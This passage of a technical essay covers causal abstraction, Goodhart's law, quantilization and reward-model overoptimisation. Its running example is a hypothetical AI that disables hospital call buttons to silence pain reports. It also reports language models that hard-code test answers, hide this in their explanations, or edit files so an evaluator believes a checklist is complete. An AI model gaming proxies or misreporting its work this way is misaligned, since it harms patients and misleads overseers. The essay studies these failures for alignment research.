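Averaging can give the signal map a smaller distance than the fitted map. Suppose 40% of patients are injured, 30% are injured and untreated, and "treatment" means D2 alone in 1% of cases. The allowed interventions are doing nothing, treating everyone and stopping pain directly. The signal map's largest average gap is 0.4 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.008, from treatment. The fitted map has a gap of 0.3, because "stopping pain" changes the chart and leaves the untreated, injured patients awake. But if an AI gave only D2, the distance would be 0.8 for the signal map and 0.4 for the fitted map, so the fitted map, which is wrong, would again have the smaller distance.

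The averaged measure still compares states context by context, which is stricter than comparing forecasts. In the earlier example, two drugs each cure one type of patient, and the person's model, with two independent coin flips per patient, predicts the same recovery rates as the fine model. If we add an irrelevant coin flip to the fine model so that it has as many contexts as the person's, every permitted context map is wrong for at least half of the patients under one of the drugs. Matching distributions under every allowed intervention therefore does not guarantee a distance of zero, although the paper states that the two are equivalent.

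### From distance to utility

Suppose the person's utility changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|U(s) − U(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′), for all coarse states s and s′.

If the worst-case distance is α, the translated state and the predicted state are never more than α apart. So for every context u and allowed intervention i,

|U(τ(M_fine(u, i))) − U(M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)))| ≤ Lα.

The first term is the carried-over utility and the second is the utility the person's model predicts. Averaging over contexts can't increase the gap, so the expected utilities also differ by at most Lα. If one allowed action's expected utility exceeds another's by more than 2Lα in the person's model, its expected carried-over utility is also higher.

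In the D2 example, pain lowers utility by 10 and treatment lowers it by 1, so L is 10. The signal map has α = 2, which gives a bound of 20. The actual error is 10, because the person predicts −1 for a patient whose carried-over utility is −11.

An average over contexts alone bounds the error in the expected utility of each allowed intervention, but not the error for an individual patient. An average over interventions doesn't guarantee the same bound for each action. Suppose an AI can send 1,000 commands, one of which disables the call button of an untreated, injured patient. With the report map, the person's model is right about the other 999 commands and wrong by 1 about this one. The average distance is 0.001, and L times the average is 0.01, yet the predicted utility of this command is off by 10. In general, if the average is ε, the predicted utility of an action with weight q can be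 off by as much as Lε/q, and that of an action with weight zero can be off by any amount. An AI that looks for high carried-over utility may choose such an action.

### Weighting the distance by what the person values

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice of distance to the user. One researcher might give height a positive weight and gender none, and another might do the opposite, so α is hard to interpret by itself.

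Suppose a person's model of a hospital has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, and the distance between two states is the fraction of variables that differ. If the model is wrong only about one patient's pain, the error α is 0.001. But if that pain is the only thing the person cares about, and it lowers a state's value by 10, then L is 10,000 and Lα is 10. The bound holds, but reporting only α would make the error look negligible. If the distance gives pain no weight, α is zero and no finite L exists.

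We can build the values into the distance instead. Let w_k be the largest change in utility that changing variable k alone can cause, and let d(s, s′) be the sum of w_k over the variables on which s and s′ differ. We can get from s to s′ by changing these variables one at a time, and no step changes the utility by more than its weight. L is therefore at most 1, and α is in units of utility. In the D2 example, the weights are 10 for pain, 1 for treatment and 0 for the rest. The signal map then has α = 10, the exact size of the person's error. (With zero weights, d is not strictly a metric, since different states can be at distance 0, but the bound doesn't need that property.)

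Using the difference in utility as the distance would be simpler, but then errors can cancel. If ten needless treatments are as bad as one patient in pain, a model that predicted the ten treatments when one patient was actually in pain would have an error of zero.

The value-weighted distance is useful for checking a person's predictions once we have a state map, but it is a bad way to choose the map. The fitted map has a value-weighted distance of zero, because its "pain" always agrees with the person's prediction and wakefulness has no weight. The evidence against that map comes from whether patients sleep, which this person doesn't value. To choose a map, we should give weight to whatever the person knows well, whether or not they value it. Neither distance accounts for harms that the person's model omits, such as numbness from a nerve block.

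### A fine model in which the person is right

We can also ask how the AI's model would have to change for the person to be right. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives a theorem for this. If the state map is constructive and the coarse model is an approximate abstraction, someone can efficiently find a *similar* fine model of which the coarse model is an exact abstraction. The construction, slightly simplified, gives each cell new equations:

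1. Translate the other cells into coarse values.
2. Use the person's equation to calculate the coarse value of this cell.
3. Give the cell some fixed setting that translates to that value.

Variables in the leftover cell stay constant unless somebody sets them. With the signal map, the result is a patient for whom D2 works.

"Similar" means only that the two fine models have the same variables, values and allowed interventions. The construction never uses α, and the new model can be very far from the original. For the report map, it produces a model in which the patient's reports get through even when the call button is broken. The existence of a similar model is therefore no evidence for a map, though a person could compare the two sets of equations to see which of their beliefs the AI rejects. "Efficiently" means in time polynomial in the number of contexts times the number of allowed interventions,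 and the number of contexts may be enormous.

As stated, the theorem fails for some interventions on part of a cell. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and the coarse model has a single variable, the light, which is always off. Setting one switch leaves the light undetermined, so it translates to no intervention on the coarse model. To keep the light off, each switch would have to match the other whenever someone set the other. No model without loops can do this. The published proof has a gap because it doesn't show that the constructed state keeps the values that the intervention set. The construction works if we allow only interventions on complete cells.

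Sometimes correcting the person's equations can't make their model exact, and they need different variables. The paper's example is a chain of three variables whose two ends are grouped into one variable. For instance, an infection causes fever and fever causes fatigue, but a person's word "illness" covers both the infection and the fatigue. Setting "illness" changes the fever, and setting the fever changes "illness", so an exact coarse model would need a loop.

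### How other measures combine errors

Other papers combine the individual gaps differently. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* describes error measures by how they combine gaps over distributions and over interventions. Most earlier work fixes one distribution, then takes either the average or the worst gap over interventions. That paper instead takes the worst distribution near the data and averages over interventions, because this is easier to compute. The Lα argument needs the reverse. The paper's measure protects against a change in the patient population but gives no guarantee about a single action.

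Schooltink and Zennaro take the maximum error over every choice of coarse variables to set and to observe. Pain alone is one such choice, so the maximum is at least as large as the error about pain, even if the other 999 variables are accurate. Their measure compares distributions, so it needs a different conversion to utility. If two distributions differ by at most v in the probability of any event, and utility covers a range of length B, their expected utilities differ by at most Bv. In the painkiller example B is 11, so v = 0.1 allows an error of up to 1.1.

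*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that its abstraction error is at most a constant times the score that its learning method minimises, provided there is a limit to how much the learned equations can magnify small differences. This error is measured in squared distance, so the bound on the error in expected utility needs a square root. If the average squared distance under an intervention is δ, and utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bound is L√δ. With L = 10 and δ = 0.01, the error in expected utility could be as large as 1, rather than the 0.1 that Lδ would give.

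### Tests on simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues, who proposed the test of ignored variables described earlier, call their full measure the *Causal Abstraction Error*. It sets randomly chosen coarse variables to random values, picks a random fine intervention that translates to this, runs both models and averages the differences. Another version starts from random fine interventions. They average because an average is easier to estimate by sampling than a maximum. The ten systems on which they compared it with other measures, each with one of its deliberate faults, were:

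| System | Fine model | Coarse model | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles | gas law | density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | population equations | prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 diffusing particles | heat equation | no diffusion |
| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating lattice | heat equation | diffusion 10 times too fast |
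| Magnet | atoms with spins | fixed grid of spins | interaction twice as strong |
| Transformer | compiled network | program that ranks numbers | ranks reversed |
| Fly embryo | gene levels in six cells | one on-off rule | wrong neighbouring cells |
| Adder | single wires | arithmetic on two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
| Half-adder | transistor voltages | logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
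| 6502 microprocessor | transistors | gates or instructions | one bit stuck at 0 |

After rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1, the researchers wanted good summaries to score at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15. Measures that compared outputs, responses to inputs or information content did not separate the two reliably. Measures based on causal abstraction did best. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but the gas needed more because its measurements were noisy.

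One of the additional experiments on subtle faults resembles the problem of values. The fine model has m = 2x and z = m + 3. The faulty coarse model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so z is always right but m is wrong. If m were the patient's pain and z the complaint, the coarse model would mislead a person who cared about the pain. Interchange intervention accuracy did not detect this fault because it checks only outputs. The Causal Abstraction Error detected it by setting m directly. When m is set to 6, the fine model gives z = 9 and the coarse model gives z = 7.

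These results are good evidence for testing with interventions, but they don't justify using the same cut-off to approve a translation of values. A summary that is completely wrong about 5% of the sampled interventions could score 0.05 and pass as good. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't exclude maps contrived to pass. They started with state maps known to be correct, which nobody has for human values.

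### Summaries that lose information

Some errors come from a person's choice of variables, and changing the equations would not remove them. Xie and colleagues point out that air-quality models often treat many organic compounds as one total, although mixtures with the same total can produce different amounts of ozone. They cite a study in which a detailed chemical model predicted 20% faster ozone production than a simplified one, largely because of how the two models represented these compounds.

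One response is to require agreement only on chosen quantities, as Xia and Bareinboim do. In their example, a food scientist replaces carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. If body mass depends only on calories, this summary is exact for effects on body mass, even if it would be useless for predicting blood sugar. To carry over human values, the chosen quantities would have to include everything the person cares about.

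*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* treats lost information as noise, which can give an error of zero even where an AI's choice matters a great deal. In the insurance example, the two cheap plans have approval rates of 90% and 10%, and the coarse model predicts 50%. The error is zero if we average the outcomes over the usual mix of plans before comparing them with the prediction, but 40 percentage points for each plan if we compare them separately. For a customer who values an approved claim at 10, the predicted value is off by 4 whichever plan an AI picks.

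Adding detail to a coarse model can reduce its average error but increase its worst error. In the paper's numbers, 80% of one company's cheap plans are the good one, and 80% of the other's are the bad one. A coarse model that includes the company can predict approval rates of 74% and 26%, which reduces the average gap between a plan's approval rate and the prediction from 40 points to 25.6. But if an AI moves a customer of the better company to the bad plan, the prediction is off by 64 points, compared with 40 for the cruder model.

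## Optimisation by the AI where the abstraction fails

A person's model can be accurate for nearly every action people ordinarily take and still mislead an AI that uses it to choose actions. The AI takes whichever action has the highest carried-over utility. If the state map overstates the utility of one action, the AI may take that action every time, even though people almost never do.

As before, giving an injured patient a drug scores −1 under both the signal map and the report map, while disabling the call button scores −10 under the signal map and 0 under the report map. Suppose the signal map is right and, in ordinary care, one injured patient in 1,000 goes untreated with a broken button. The maps differ by 10 for that patient and agree about the rest, so they differ by 0.01 on average. A comparison of the maps on 1,000 random injured patients would have a 37% chance of finding no difference.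 But an AI that maximises utility under the report map disables every injured patient's button, and the report map overestimates the utility by 10 each time.

The AI can exploit errors in the map without knowing that the map is wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. It notes that merely keeping the highest-scoring outputs can make a rare error common.

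### Errors on every action and errors on average

Let V(a) be the expected carried-over utility of action a under the right state map, and V̂(a) its value under the map the AI uses. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every available action. If the AI chooses â and the best action is a*, then

V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − ε ≥ V̂(a*) − ε ≥ V(a*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest V̂. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best action. The loss can reach 2ε if the map overstates the value of â by ε and understates the value of a* by ε. The report map is right about the drug and overstates the value of disabling the button by 10, so the loss here can be at most 10. The actual loss is 9, because the patient ends up at −10 instead of −1.

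An average error gives no such bound, as the earlier case of the 1,000 commands showed, and reducing it may not help. If the hospital repaired its call buttons so that only one injured patient in 10,000 had a broken button and went untreated, the average difference between the maps would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but the AI would still disable every button.

A worst-case measure of abstraction error can give an upper bound on ε. Suppose the person's model is an approximate abstraction with error α₁ under one map and α₂ under the other, and that both maps translate the contexts and the AI's actions identically. The two translated states are then within α₁ and α₂ of the same prediction, so they are at most α₁ + α₂ apart. If utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, ε is at most L(α₁ + α₂). With the person's original equation for pain, the signal map has no error and the report map gets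 one variable wrong, so ε is at most 10 × 1 = 10. The bound can fail if the maps translate contexts differently. If the person's equation has the noise term W, the report map can set W = K, so both maps have no error, but the utilities they give for disabling the button still differ by 10.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

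In the *regressional* variant, choosing the action with the highest score also favours actions whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 actions have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the map adds an independent error from the same distribution to each. The top score will average about 4.6, but that action will be worth only about 2.3 on average, while the best action is worth about 3.2. The AI overestimates the value of its choice and usually misses the best action, though it does far better than a random choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since a Bayesian can correct for the expected error. In this example, the correction halves every score, which removes the overestimate but leaves the ranking unchanged.

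*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, so that very large errors are more common than very large true values, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. The report map's errors are closer to this case, because they are zero for nearly all patients and large for a few.

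In the *extremal* variant, the measure works only in the range where people have observed it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An AI that sends patients to the ward with the fewest pain reports could encounter this problem without tampering with the buttons, because the ward with no reports may be one where the buttons don't work.

In the *causal* variant, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters grades does not make the students learn more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may reward length, and selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

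In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant name one form after a story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this form, an agent with an incentive to improve a measure changes a cause of it that had previously been constant. Disabling a call button fits this description closely.

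The variants need different tests. Data on more patients in ordinary care can reduce regressional errors, but it reveals little about a variable that never changes there, which may be true of K.

### Values that the person's model leaves out

Even the signal map carries over only what the person's model contains. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to everything else. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot could otherwise reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes.

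Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the algorithm optimises only revenue and quality. The total can rise as high as 20 along the way, when each attribute is 5. But if no attribute can go below zero, the algorithm ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

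Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Roughly, compactness means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without exceeding the available resources or pushing total utility below a fixed level. Neth raises two objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, the lower limits on the attributes may not be low enough in reality for the theorem to apply. In Neth's example, someone who values x + y and starts from (2, 2) ends with 4.25 after an optimiser maximises x alone, which is slightly better than the initial 4. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can plainly do harm in such cases too.

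Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and any feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds and the optimisation converges, the result is worse than doing nothing. The condition seems plausible for a hospital. Suppose the person's model doesn't contain patients' ability to call for help, and the call system uses money that could pay for painkillers. An AI that keeps optimising under the signal map will eventually shut the system down, and the person may well prefer the hospital as it was. But the theorem depends on competition for resources. If the call system cost nothing, the AI would have no reason to shut it down.

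Changing the objective as circumstances change can prevent the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this leads to the best state if the objective always includes the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive, and the AI holds the others fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, when the proxy was used because they are hard to measure. Stopping the AI when things get worse is less demanding, but staff who judge by complaints would not stop an AI that disables call buttons, because complaints would fall.

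### Sampling from the best actions instead of taking the top one

Jessica Taylor, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit how hard an AI searches. A *q-quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what people ordinarily do. It ranks the actions by the utility it has and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

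expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The AI does not need to know what the cost is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

We can take the cost to be the amount by which the report map overstates an action. It is never negative, because in this example patients never report pain without a pain signal. In ordinary care its average is 0.01, so it is at most 0.1 for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 1 for a 0.01-quantilizer. To see the whole effect, suppose staff give 89.9% of injured patients a drug, do nothing for 10%, and leave 0.1% untreated with a disabled button:

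| Fraction q | Chance of disabling the button | Utility with report map | Utility with signal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 0.1% | −1.899 | −1.909 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | −0.999 | −1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 0.001 or less | 100% | 0 | −10 |

As q shrinks, utility under the report map keeps rising, while the patient's real situation improves and then collapses. The last two columns differ by 0.01/q in every row down to q = 0.001, so the bound is exact here. Someone who knew that the map overstated the utility of actions by 0.01 on average, but not which action it got wrong, could have calculated the last column as a guaranteed minimum and chosen q = 0.9.

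The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If staff never disable buttons, the quantilizer won't either, but it also won't discover a new treatment. If ordinary actions are already risky, multiplying their expected harm by 1/q may be unacceptable. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose one broken button is harmless, because the patient in the next bed can call for help, but two together are dangerous. In ordinary care, both are broken with probability 0.001², or one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides about each patient separately disables both with probability 0.01², which is 100 times as likely rather than 10. It could keep the increase within a factor of 10 by ranking and sampling plans for the whole ward.

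*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if the map can also understate the values of actions. Understatements can then offset overstatements in the average. If the map understates values by up to c, the guaranteed minimum falls by c(1 − q)/q, which is 9 for q = 0.1 and c = 1. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If the map can understate values without limit but overstate them only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising, rather than from anything in between.

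Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately poor objectives. One was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Trained optimisers exploited the objective in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure. A 0.01-quantilizer was also clearly better than plain imitation of human players at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

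Maximising utility minus a penalty for unusual actions looks similar, but *When to use quantilization* points out that such an AI still settles on a single action, so its loss can be unlimited. In the injured patient example, suppose the penalty is λ times the logarithm of 1 over the action's base probability. The AI then always gives the drug if λ is above about 0.15, and always disables the button if λ is below that.

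### Evidence from language models

Developers train language models on a proxy too, usually a *reward model* that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They commonly use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. This divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

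This limit is weaker than a quantilizer's because the divergence is an average, so an AI can concentrate its budget on one rare action. A 0.1-quantilizer never has a divergence above log 10, about 2.3, and disables at most 1% of buttons. But an AI that optimises the report map with a budget of 2.3 can disable the button for about 42% of injured patients, which gives an average utility of −4.8.

In experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large reward model stood in for human judgement and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, quality by the large model's standard rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of evidence behind the proxy. If the true values of answers are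 normally distributed with standard deviation σ, M comparisons and a divergence budget K allow a gain of at most

σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the maximum gain is about 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Three hundred times as much evidence therefore supports only a third more improvement. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K only in proportion to the logarithm of pM, because further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

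The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. This is good evidence about typical gains, but the judge was itself a model. The theory also assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, which assigns little probability to an answer that does enormous harm.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study such harm in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed and slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The table for the injured patient has the same pattern, with the best results at a moderate q.

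*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that its findings might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy on purpose, which models were then too weak to do. Later models have satisfied the measure without doing the task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions models that pass software tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Neth cites a 2025 finding that models obscure this kind of behaviour in their explanations. Lang and Forré describe an experiment in which a language model edited a file so that a simulated evaluator believed a checklist was complete, which is very close to silencing a pain report. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that large models usually fail by learning to look good to the evaluator rather than by collapsing completely, so the score does not reveal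 the failure.

### If the state map is right

Someone could reply that the right state map would make all this harmless. The carried-over utility would then be the person's own utility, so ε would be zero and searching harder would only find better actions. The person's mistakes about medicine would do no damage, because the AI predicts with its own model. On this view, the fix for the disabled buttons is to replace the report map and let the AI search as hard as it can.

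The argument is valid if the person's model includes everything they value and the AI's predictions are accurate, since a search also favours actions whose results the AI overestimates. But somebody has to choose the map, and most of the available evidence comes from ordinary cases in which the candidate maps agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, which can fit the observed preferences well and still fail once a system optimises them. Watching what people do may not settle the choice either, because, as *The Pointers Problem* observes, even a perfectly rational person acts on estimates of hidden variables. For example, a nurse who learns about pain only from reports would treat the same patients whichever of the two things "pain" meant.

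Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines a person's values only up to an ambiguity, which disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the cases they see are varied enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. For example, a patient's score might be the sum of a weight for a pain signal and a weight for a pain report. If the signal and report always occur together, feedback can show that the weights add up to −10, but not how to divide them. An AI that divides them equally scores disabling the button at −5, because that stops the report but not the signal. It scores giving the drug at −1, so it still gives the drug. It would disable the button only if more than 90% of the weight were on the report. But if the patient is allergic to both drugs, doing nothing scores −10, and any weight on the report makes disabling the button look better. The same numbers apply to an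 AI that is unsure which map is right and averages over them.

It is safer to judge each action by its worst score under any plausible map. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains systems this way, using the worst score under any proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward. If the candidates are the signal and report maps, the drug's worst score is −1, while doing nothing and disabling the button each have a worst score of −10, so the AI gives the drug. If the patient is allergic, the AI has no reason to disable the button, because doing so scores no better than doing nothing.

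This protects the patient only if the right map is among the candidates, and having too many candidates also does harm. Suppose we add a map under which every injured patient is in pain, treated or not. The drug's worst score is then −11, and the AI leaves the patient untreated. In a hospital that treats few patients, this map would correlate well with real pain, so a correlation test might keep it, but checking it against the person's causal beliefs would exclude it because the person expects treatment to stop pain.

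## Counterfactuals, harm and actual causes

A state map translates only the state that occurs, but people regret an infection more if another choice would have prevented it, and they blame whoever caused it.

### Two hospitals with the same infection rate

In an invented example, X is the bed a patient gets (0 or 1), Y = 1 means the patient has an infection, and U is a fair coin flip that doesn't affect the choice of bed. In the *contaminated-bed model*, bed 1 is contaminated if U = 0 and bed 0 is contaminated if U = 1, so Y = X ⊕ U. In the *carrier model*, the patient arrives infected if U = 1 and the bed makes no difference, so Y = U.

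In both models, half of the patients are infected whichever bed the hospital chooses. The probabilities also match if nobody intervenes or if someone sets Y directly, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, with the variables left unchanged. But every infected patient in the contaminated-bed model would have been well in the other bed, while none in the carrier model would have been. Suppose a person assigns a utility of −10 to an avoidable infection and −5 to an unavoidable one. The expected utility is then −5 in the contaminated-bed model and −2.5 in the carrier model. Exactness guarantees equal expected utilities only if utility depends solely on the state that occurs.

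*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* describes a long debate about counterfactuals in models that contain only the probabilities. Judea Pearl holds that the counterfactual has a definite answer, which data may not reveal. Philip Dawid holds that in many such cases there is no answer. As a compromise, the paper proposes treating the outcomes under different values of X as independent in models that leave out no causes. If q is the infection rate in bed 0, an infected patient in bed 1 would then have been well in bed 0 with probability 1 − q, which is 1/2 here. That is wrong for both hospitals, but the proposal doesn't strictly apply to them because a model with only X and Y leaves out U.

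The pair fails the test for a uniform transformation. If U = 0 with certainty, everyone in bed 1 of the contaminated-bed model is infected and nobody in bed 0 is. The carrier model can't match this, because its infection rate is the same for both beds whatever distribution we give its coin. The test fails in the other direction for the same reason.

### Which counterfactuals a context map preserves

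A uniform transformation uses the same context map for every allowed intervention, so it correctly translates both what happened and what would have happened under any other allowed intervention. The probabilities of counterfactuals also match if the coarse model uses the distribution that the context map carries over.

That distribution may differ from the person's beliefs. Suppose the person's model has a noise variable with four values: the patient falls ill in both beds, in neither, only in bed 0 or only in bed 1. This model is a uniform transformation of both hospital models. If the person thinks the bed never matters but the AI's model correctly represents one bed as contaminated, the carried-over distribution replaces the person's belief with the AI's. We want this replacement when judging whether an infection was avoidable.

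*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) defines abstraction directly in terms of translating counterfactuals between models. In its example, the fine model distinguishes aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg, and the coarse model records only whether someone took aspirin. Merging the doses is valid if each individual would have the same outcome at every dose. The same condition made the choice between two working painkillers harmless. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* treats counterfactual abstraction as one case of a general framework that also covers exact transformations.

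*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* raises a more basic difficulty. Language users have never decided which microscopic states count as "civil war" or "being grateful", so concepts like these have no stable state map. If a person cares whether a friend would have been grateful, there may be no fact for the AI to look up until someone makes the concept more precise.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause

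Counterfactuals don't settle who caused something. In a story that *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) credits to Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people say Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning a cause of a particular event, to handle such cases. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold, where X may be one variable or several:

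- X = x and the event both happened.
- We can find some other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change X, the event doesn't happen.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sets out the usual variables for the story. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and we can write BS for the bottle shattering:

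- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, and Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1) but Billy's doesn't (BH = 0). If we hold BH at 0 and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we stop Billy instead, Suzy's rock still hits whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) reaches the same verdicts and also counts Suzy's hit as a cause.

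### Dropping the two hits

Now let the coarse model contain only the throws and the bottle, with BS = ST or BT. This matches the fine model under every intervention on those three variables, since "ST, or BT and not ST" is the same as "ST or BT". With SH and BH in the leftover cell, it is a constructive abstraction if we test only interventions on complete cells. Yet the verdicts change:

| Candidate cause | With the hits | Throws only |
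|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | a cause | not a cause by itself |
| Billy's throw | not a cause | not a cause by itself |
| Both throws together | not a cause, because Suzy's is enough | a cause |

In the smaller model, Suzy and Billy have symmetric roles, and each throw is part of a joint cause. Halpern notes that he and Pearl added the extra variables to show that the roles differ.

The stricter *mechanism-level* abstraction in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* does not rule out the throws-only model. It requires every coarse equation to correspond to its own part of the fine model. The throws-only model also meets this requirement, because the two hits lie between the throws and the shattering and affect nothing else. Beckers and Halpern's literal rule for strong abstraction does rule it out. The rule translates do(SH=0) as doing nothing, but if only Suzy throws, preventing her hit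 keeps the bottle from shattering. However, this rule is too strict to be the remedy, because it would also rule out a model of pain that omits the nerve between the injury and the pain signal.

Removing a variable from a model can also make a cause disappear. In a variant from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Billy throws exactly when Suzy doesn't (BT = not ST), and the bottle shatters if either throws (BS = ST or BT). Suzy throws, so Billy doesn't. If we hold BT at 0, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. If we drop Billy from the model, the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, so her throw is no longer a cause of anything.

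### What the coarse verdict still guarantees

Agreement on complete cells does provide a guarantee in one direction, from causes in the coarse model to causes in the fine model. Suppose X = x is a cause of an event in the coarse model. Then changing X, while holding some other coarse variables at their actual values, prevents the event. We can do the same in the fine model by changing the cells for X and holding the cells for those other variables at their actual settings. Because the two models agree, this also prevents the event in the fine model. So the fine variables in the cells for X, or some smaller group of them, are a cause there.

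So every cause in the coarse model contains a cause in the fine model, but it may also include events that are not causes. The joint cause in the throws-only model contains Suzy's throw, which is a cause in the fine model, and Billy's, which is not. If a single variable is a cause by itself in the coarse model and the fine model contains the same variable, it is still a cause there. But adding detail can show that a variable that was only part of a joint cause is not a cause, and it can reveal a cause that the coarse model missed.

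### Two painkillers at once

An injured patient receives two painkillers, either of which is enough to stop the pain. In the person's model, treatment is a cause of the patient being free of pain, because the patient would have been in pain without it. In the fine model, removing only one drug changes nothing, so the cause is the two drugs together and each drug is only part of it.

These verdicts are consistent if T = 1 stands for the whole setting of its cell. But suppose different doctors gave the two drugs, and the person wants to know whom to thank. Compared with no treatment, treatment raises the patient's utility by 9, from −10 to −1. Compared with withholding one drug, giving that drug doesn't change the patient's utility. The person's model can't express the second comparison, because withholding one drug has no translation.

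If drug 1 instead acts first and prevents drug 2 from taking effect, the case has the same structure as the bottle example, and the doctor who gave drug 1 is the sole cause of the relief. The person's model gives the same result about treatment whether or not drug 1 blocks drug 2.

### When two models agree about causes

Beckers and Halpern left the relation between actual causes in different models to future work. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) considered the simpler case in which one model is formed just by dropping variables from another. Halpern had proposed that two such models are equivalent if they agree on all counterfactuals about their shared variables. Beckers argues that this condition is too weak. In one example, A can bring about E only through B, and C blocks B but can bring about E by itself. Dropping B preserves every counterfactual about the remaining variables,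 but it makes A and C look like equal contributors when both are present.

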